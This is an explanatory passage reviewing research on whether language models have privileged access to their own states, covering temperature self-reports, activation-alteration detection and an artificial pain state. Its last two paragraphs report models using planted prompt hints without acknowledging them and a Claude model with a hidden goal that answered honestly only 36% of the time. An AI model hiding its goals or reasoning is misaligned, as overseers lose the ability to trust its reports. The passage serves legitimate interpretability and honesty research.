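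Reports of beliefs and motives may need what philosophers call privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own states that outside observers can't get from the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can feel but others must infer. It also describes a model that seemed to have self-knowledge because it could identify its temperature, the setting that controls how random its wording is. Later work found that the model's reports followed the style of the text it had just written rather than the actual setting, so an outsider could have made the same guess.

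The evidence on privileged access is mixed, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one study, models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations outperformed other models trained to predict the same behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports in the grammar study. The overview also reports that models used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

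Changing a model's internal state directly gives a cleaner test, because the visible text stays the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether a model could detect that researchers had altered its activations and identify the position of the change. Reports had to be accurate and depend causally on the altered state. The study found evidence that models process information about the change before they answer.

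*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a more negative result for an artificial pain state. The state changed the model's behaviour, researchers could detect it inside the model at the point where the answer formed, and training could teach the model to name it without error. But when researchers simply asked, the model reported pain hardly more often than in matched control conditions, with one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

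Better honesty training would not necessarily get a model to disclose its goals. Cooney and colleagues consider it likely that even an honest model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Wang and colleagues made the least progress on a Claude model with a hidden goal, which answered honestly only 36% of the time after honesty training. They could not tell how often the model was concealing its goal in the remaining cases and how often it was unaware of it, because they did not know how well the model understood its own goal.
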